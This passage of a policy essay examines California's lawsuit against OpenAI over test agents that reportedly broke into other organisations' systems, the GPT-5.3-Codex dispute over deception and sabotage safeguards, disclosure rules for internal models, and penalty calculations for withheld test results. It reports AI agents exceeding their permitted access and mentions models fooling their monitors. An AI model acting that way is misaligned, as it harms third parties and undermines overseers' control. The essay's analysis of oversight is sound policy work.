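The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers the wider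 community. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But if SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident, it offered the state little help with the central event in the case.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI thwarted his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks.

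OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state disagrees about severity and points to the Australian breach. Pusateri also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company would keep sharing information with the state (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

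Both sides could be partly right about the stonewalling, since a company can hold several briefings and still not hand over the records officials requested. The dispute would be easier to judge if officials asked for a table giving the date of each incident, the systems affected and the day the company found out, because a company would find it harder to defend leaving an incident out of the table than giving a vague briefing.

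Bonta also argues that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. To prove the damage from each of the 80 incidents, the state would need records it says it cannot get. Its nuisance claim instead rests largely on the danger of unsafe testing.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation, as it did in the case over Bittner's bank accounts. If the court counted one violation per loss of control, the two named OpenAI entities would owe a combined $400,000 for 80 incidents, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted one violation per customer who had read a misleading safety statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion for a million customers.

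The other remedies may be a greater threat to OpenAI. The state wants a court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over evidence before trial. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling first.

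If developers expect lawsuits to expose their internal records, they will think withheld information is more likely to come out and have more reason to report early. They may also keep fewer records. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records about Hugging Face, which reduces that risk for this incident but not for future ones.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A test result, unlike an intrusion, leaves no traces on someone else's computers, so outsiders depend on what the developer publishes.

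OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety research that the framework requires for that category, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so failing to do so can break the law.

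OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguously worded and required the extra safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for extended periods. It concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

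The alleged breach would count as a violation even without proof of harm. Detection was also nearly certain, because the framework and the report on the model were both public. The weak point was the penalty, which was capped at $1 million per violation. If the safeguards would have cost more than that, a developer that considered only the fine would gain by leaving them out, even if it was sure to be caught. Several violations would raise the total, but probably not enough to justify a long delay to a major product.

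OpenAI faced this accusation because it had disclosed the "high" classification. If it had rated the model lower, the Midas Project would have had no promise to compare with its conduct. A law that penalises only broken commitments therefore gives developers a reason to choose a lower rating. Officials could counter this by requiring developers to report test scores as well as ratings, since a lenient rating is easier to justify than a false score.

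The dispute also involved autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. If the duty to add safeguards depends on proof of autonomy, a developer benefits from having no good test for it. A framework could instead treat a model as autonomous until tests show otherwise, so that a developer without a good test would have to add the safeguards.

### Information about models used inside a company

Outsiders know even less about models that a developer uses for its own research. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU's code asks developers to describe how they have used a model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that neither specifies the information to be disclosed. They propose questions in four categories:

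- **Capabilities:** how the model differs from those on sale, for example through a jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- **Usage:** which tasks it performs, how long it works without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tested if it can fool the monitors.
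- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

The proposal covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or producing training data, even if the company also sells access to it. A developer therefore could not avoid reporting by releasing a model to a few customers. Developers would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

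These questions would make penalties easier to apply. A regulator can't easily call a two-page risk summary incomplete if the law does not specify what it must contain. If the law requires a company to report what share of changes a human expert reviews, a blank answer is an obvious breach, and even a modest penalty would discourage it. A false answer is harder to catch because the regulator would have to compare it with the company's own records, which is another reason to allow audits.

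Developers have some good reasons not to publish the answers. Details of computing use could reveal a new training run to competitors, and news that one company had shifted much of its computing to internal research could push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. They accept that regulators may still object to what they read. For a developer with an alarming result, that risk may be the main drawback of disclosure.

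There is some evidence that outside access can uncover problems that companies miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had agreed to the exercise, so it does not show what an outsider would find at a company with something to hide.

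### An invented case: a withheld test result

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €30 billion and plans to release a new model in three months. An internal test shows that the model could help someone with no expertise attack a city's water supply, and a repeat test confirms the result. The law requires developers to report such findings within 15 days. The developer says nothing, and no one outside the company has used the model.

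Reporting the result would delay the release by three months and lose the developer €150 million in profit. The developer would also spend €30 million on extra tests and safeguards and lose €20 million from customers who went elsewhere. Disclosure would therefore cost it €200 million. If the developer withholds the result, there is an assumed 20% chance that a whistleblower or audit reveals it, in which case the developer loses the €200 million anyway and also pays the penalty.

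| Penalty | Amount | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | €1 million | €40.2 million | Silence |
| Fixed 1% of turnover | €300 million | €100 million | Silence |
| 3% ceiling, half imposed | €450 million | €130 million | Silence |
| 3% ceiling, imposed in full | €900 million | €220 million | Reporting |

The developer would report only if it believed officials would impose a penalty of at least €800 million, or 89% of the 3% ceiling. Even Facebook's merger fine was only about half of the maximum in that case.

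The fixed 1% penalty deters more than the penalty capped at 3% if the developer expects officials to impose less than a third of the cap, but an EU court would probably find the fixed penalty disproportionate for minor breaches.

These results assume that the regulator does not have to prove harm. If it did, all three penalties would be zero, because nobody outside the company has used the model. Staying silent would cost the developer €40 million on average, and it would have no reason to report.

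### How the result changes with the assumptions

The developer's cost of disclosure and the chance of discovery are both guesses, so the next table shows how much they matter. It gives the smallest penalty that would make the developer report, followed by the formulas that produce a penalty at least that large. "3%" means the ceiling imposed in full.

| Cost of disclosure | 5% chance of discovery | 20% chance | 50% chance |
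|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €380 million (3%) | €80 million (1% and 3%) | €20 million (1% and 3%) |
| €200 million | €3.8 billion (none) | €800 million (3%) | €200 million (1% and 3%) |
| €1 billion | €19 billion (none) | €4 billion (none) | €1 billion (none) |

The flat €1 million fine is too small to deter withholding in every cell. If disclosure would cost €200 million, the fine would work only if the chance of discovery was at least 99.5%. That threshold falls to 40% for the fixed 1% fine and about 18% for the full 3% fine.

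A larger developer would face larger penalties for withholding the same information. In the original example, the necessary penalty of €800 million would require a turnover of €80 billion at the fixed 1% rate, or about €27 billion at the full 3%.

Audits can make up for some of these gaps. If auditors find a hidden result 80% of the time, auditing one model in five at random raises the chance of discovery from 5% to about 20%, which makes the full 3% enough. For the fixed 1% to be enough, the regulator would have to audit nearly half of all models.

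Once the model is released, outsiders may find the dangerous capability themselves, so the chance of discovery might rise to 60%. But by then the developer has earned the profit it would have lost to a delay. If a late discovery costs it only the penalty, that penalty must be at least €333 million to deter withholding. The fixed 1% penalty is slightly below that amount, while officials could reach it by imposing only 37% of the ceiling.

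The hardest case is a model that the developer never releases but uses for its own research. Suppose reporting the result would lead officials to restrict the model for two months, losing the developer research time worth €500 million. With no customers to notice the problem, the chance of discovery may be only 5%, so the penalty would have to be €9.5 billion, almost a third of the developer's turnover. If audits were as effective as those above, the regulator would have to examine just over 40% of such models for the full 3% penalty to be enough.

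Regulators can also make disclosure less costly. In the original example, keeping the report confidential might save the developer the €20 million from lost customers, which would reduce the necessary penalty from €800 million to €720 million. Reviewing the result in six weeks instead of three months would save another €75 million. Disclosure would then cost €105 million, and a penalty of €420 million, less than half of the ceiling, would be enough.
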